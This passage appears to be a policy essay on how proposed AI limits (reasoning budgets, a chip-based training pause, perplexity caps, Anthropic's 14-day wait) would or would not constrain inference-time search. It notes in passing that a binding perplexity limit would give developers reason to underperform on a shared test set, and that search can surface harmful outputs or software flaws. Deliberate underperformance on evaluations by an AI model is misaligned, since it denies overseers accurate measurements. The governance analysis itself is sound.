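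A cap on each task would be more precise, but the provider would need to know which requests belong to the same task, and a customer can split a task into many requests. Caparelli Piochi proposes a milder rule that would have developers declare the maximum reasoning budget for each call and support it with signed specifications and logs. This figure doesn't capture best-of-N sampling, because a company could declare a limit of 32,000 tokens per call and still make fifty calls for every question. The poster notes that a single task for an AI agent can involve hundreds of calls, so the declaration would have to cover whole tasks to be useful. The proposal also depends on the provider controlling the hardware. For models that anyone can download, Caparelli Piochi would accept a written disclosure instead, which wouldn't limit what users do.

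### Chips that can run models but not train them

In October 2026, an interdisciplinary group proposed a "hardwired pause", which three of its members from the University of California, Berkeley, describe in Mint. Governments would stop production of chips that can train frontier models, then phase out existing ones. Factories could keep making chips for fast inference on approved models. Some would have a model's weights built into the circuits, so they couldn't run any other model.

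The plan relies on the chip supply chain having very few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and its machines depend on mirrors from a single German firm. The group accepts that nobody may be able to detect one computer training a small model. But training a model far beyond the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the owner would have to convince the world that the chips were being used for something else.

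This proposal would barely restrict search and might encourage it. Only the language model has to run on the special chip, while the search procedure, test suite and proof checker can run on an ordinary processor. If the new chips cut the cost of each answer to a tenth, a firm that samples 20 programs could sample 200 for the same money. And if nobody could train a larger model, better search would be one of the few ways left to improve on a competitor's results.

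Once the old chips were gone, however, the pause would prevent a company from training a large model on the best answers that a search found. The company could still collect those answers, but expert iteration would stop at that first step. No one could train large new verifiers either, although researchers could still train small ones or prompt an approved model to act as a judge.

The group would allow some internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. Someone would have to decide whether training a process reward model belongs there. The pause also needs a fairly complete count of existing chips, and the group acknowledges that states might not sustain the pause without that count.

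### Why a limit on perplexity misses search

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that someone else has written. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports its logarithm, which for a text of T tokens is

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

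Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 before seeing each one. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.61, and the log-perplexity is their average, 0.84. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. No model can reach 0 on real text, because real text isn't fully predictable, and nobody knows how low the score can go.

Pachocki measures OpenAI's models by their log loss on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics, and he expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose only from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model, and would be about 50%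 in the range where he expects the further capabilities.

For controlling training, a limit like this has an advantage over a cap on FLOP. It applies to the trained model rather than the computation used to train it, so it wouldn't have to fall as training methods improved. Developers who kept to it could go on studying training methods, although others might use what they published.

Search, by contrast, can improve results without changing perplexity. To measure perplexity, a program shows the model an existing text and records the probability the model gives each token. The model doesn't write an answer, so there is nothing to search over. In the example of the second-largest number, the model gave the right token a probability of 27%. Ten attempts and a reliable test raise the chance of finding a correct program to about 96%, but the model still gives that token a probability of 27%.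 A better verifier or rule for revising programs wouldn't change that probability either.

Pachocki similarly concedes that letting a model reason in writing doesn't lower its perplexity, even though it greatly increases what the model can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi criticizes the measure, noting that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 on OpenAI's graph, although almost three years separated them. Most of the company's progress in that period came from reasoning and other training after the first stage. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would probably have allowed most of that progress.

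The "other measurements" could cover this gap, but Pachocki's essay doesn't name them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that the essay also doesn't give the first limit or a starting date. The essay is a little clearer about the condition for going past a limit. Developers would have to reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to current methods that read a model's written reasoning. In a later essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman suggested monitorability and model evaluations as measures, according to Business Standard. Evaluations could detect the effects of search only if the evaluators ran a search.

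Comparing companies is difficult too. A model that divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens has more to predict each time and tends to score worse per token. Microsoft could report a comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because the model uses OpenAI's tokens and Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data. Measuring loss per byte of text, as Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested, would remove the effect of different tokens, but developers would still need a shared test set. If the limit were binding, they would also have a reason to do badly on that set, for instance by training on less text that resembles it.

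### Waiting before using a new model for research

Eight days after Pachocki's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Safety and security work can start immediately. He also wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait about 60 to 90 days when a new model is significantly more powerful. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that a government agency could extend this period, and that Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

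The wait restricts what a company may use a new model for, and it applies to search only in some cases. It would delay Anthropic from using the new model to run a search that produces training data for the next one, or from testing whether the new model could help design a better training method. But an engineer testing a better tree search to improve answers for customers could say this was work on the present model, not its successor. The reported rule also would not stop the engineer from developing the search on an older model and applying it to the new one two weeks later.

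The more often a company trains a new frontier model, the more the wait slows its cycle of search and training. If it trains one every three months, a 14-day wait would take up about 15% of that time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up between two-thirds and nearly all of it.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer, objects that outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has kept to the 14 days, and that the company decides what counts as safety work. The second objection is serious for search, because the same best-of-N program can look for a model's most harmful answers or its best ones. Another of Amodei's proposals could partly address this. He wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like that of employees, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An evaluator who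 could read the company's code and internal plans would have a much better chance of telling the two uses apart than an inspector who saw only the chips.

Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without adequate safeguards, and he considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. His approach could cover the effects of search if regulators tested models together with search programs.

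### Would a dangerous search need a large cluster?

Governments might not need a separate rule on search if dangerous results required so much inference that only large clusters already under monitoring could produce them. Barnett (2026) raises this possibility in *The Closing Window*, though he also lists inference scaling among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and classes it as almost impossible to reverse.

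The 16-chip calculation supports this only in part. With the 70-billion-parameter model, 10,000 attempts at one question would take about six minutes at the maximum rate and an hour at a tenth of it. At the slower rate, 100,000 attempts would take about ten hours. A small group with one hard problem could therefore manage without a large cluster if it had a model that can sometimes solve the problem and a verifier that can recognise the solution. A proof checker or a good test suite might be a good enough verifier. With a weaker one, most of the extra attempts would be wasted, and some would make the result worse.

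Barnett's argument is stronger for larger models and longer tasks. He puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. Sixteen H100s, with about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, could hold such a model but would have little room left to work on many answers at once. An agent that used a million tokens would do 250 times as much work per attempt as in the calculation, cutting the maximum to fewer than 10,000 attempts a day. The most capable closed models also run in their owners' data centres, where inspectors could watch them.

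The argument is also stronger when the danger comes from doing many tasks at once. Automating a whole laboratory's research would take many copies of a model working for weeks, and a group with sixteen chips couldn't run enough of them. But finding one flaw in a widely used program might take only one successful search.

Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few are enough to run it. If a model were dangerous in ordinary use, governments would therefore have to watch even small clusters. Search would extend this problem to models that are harmless with one attempt but dangerous with 10,000. If anyone could download such a model, a ban on search research wouldn't help much, because best-of-N sampling is already public and takes three steps. Barnett considers it far less burdensome to avoid training dangerous models. For this to prevent dangerous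 uses of search, developers would have to find out what a model can do with thousands of attempts before they release its weights.
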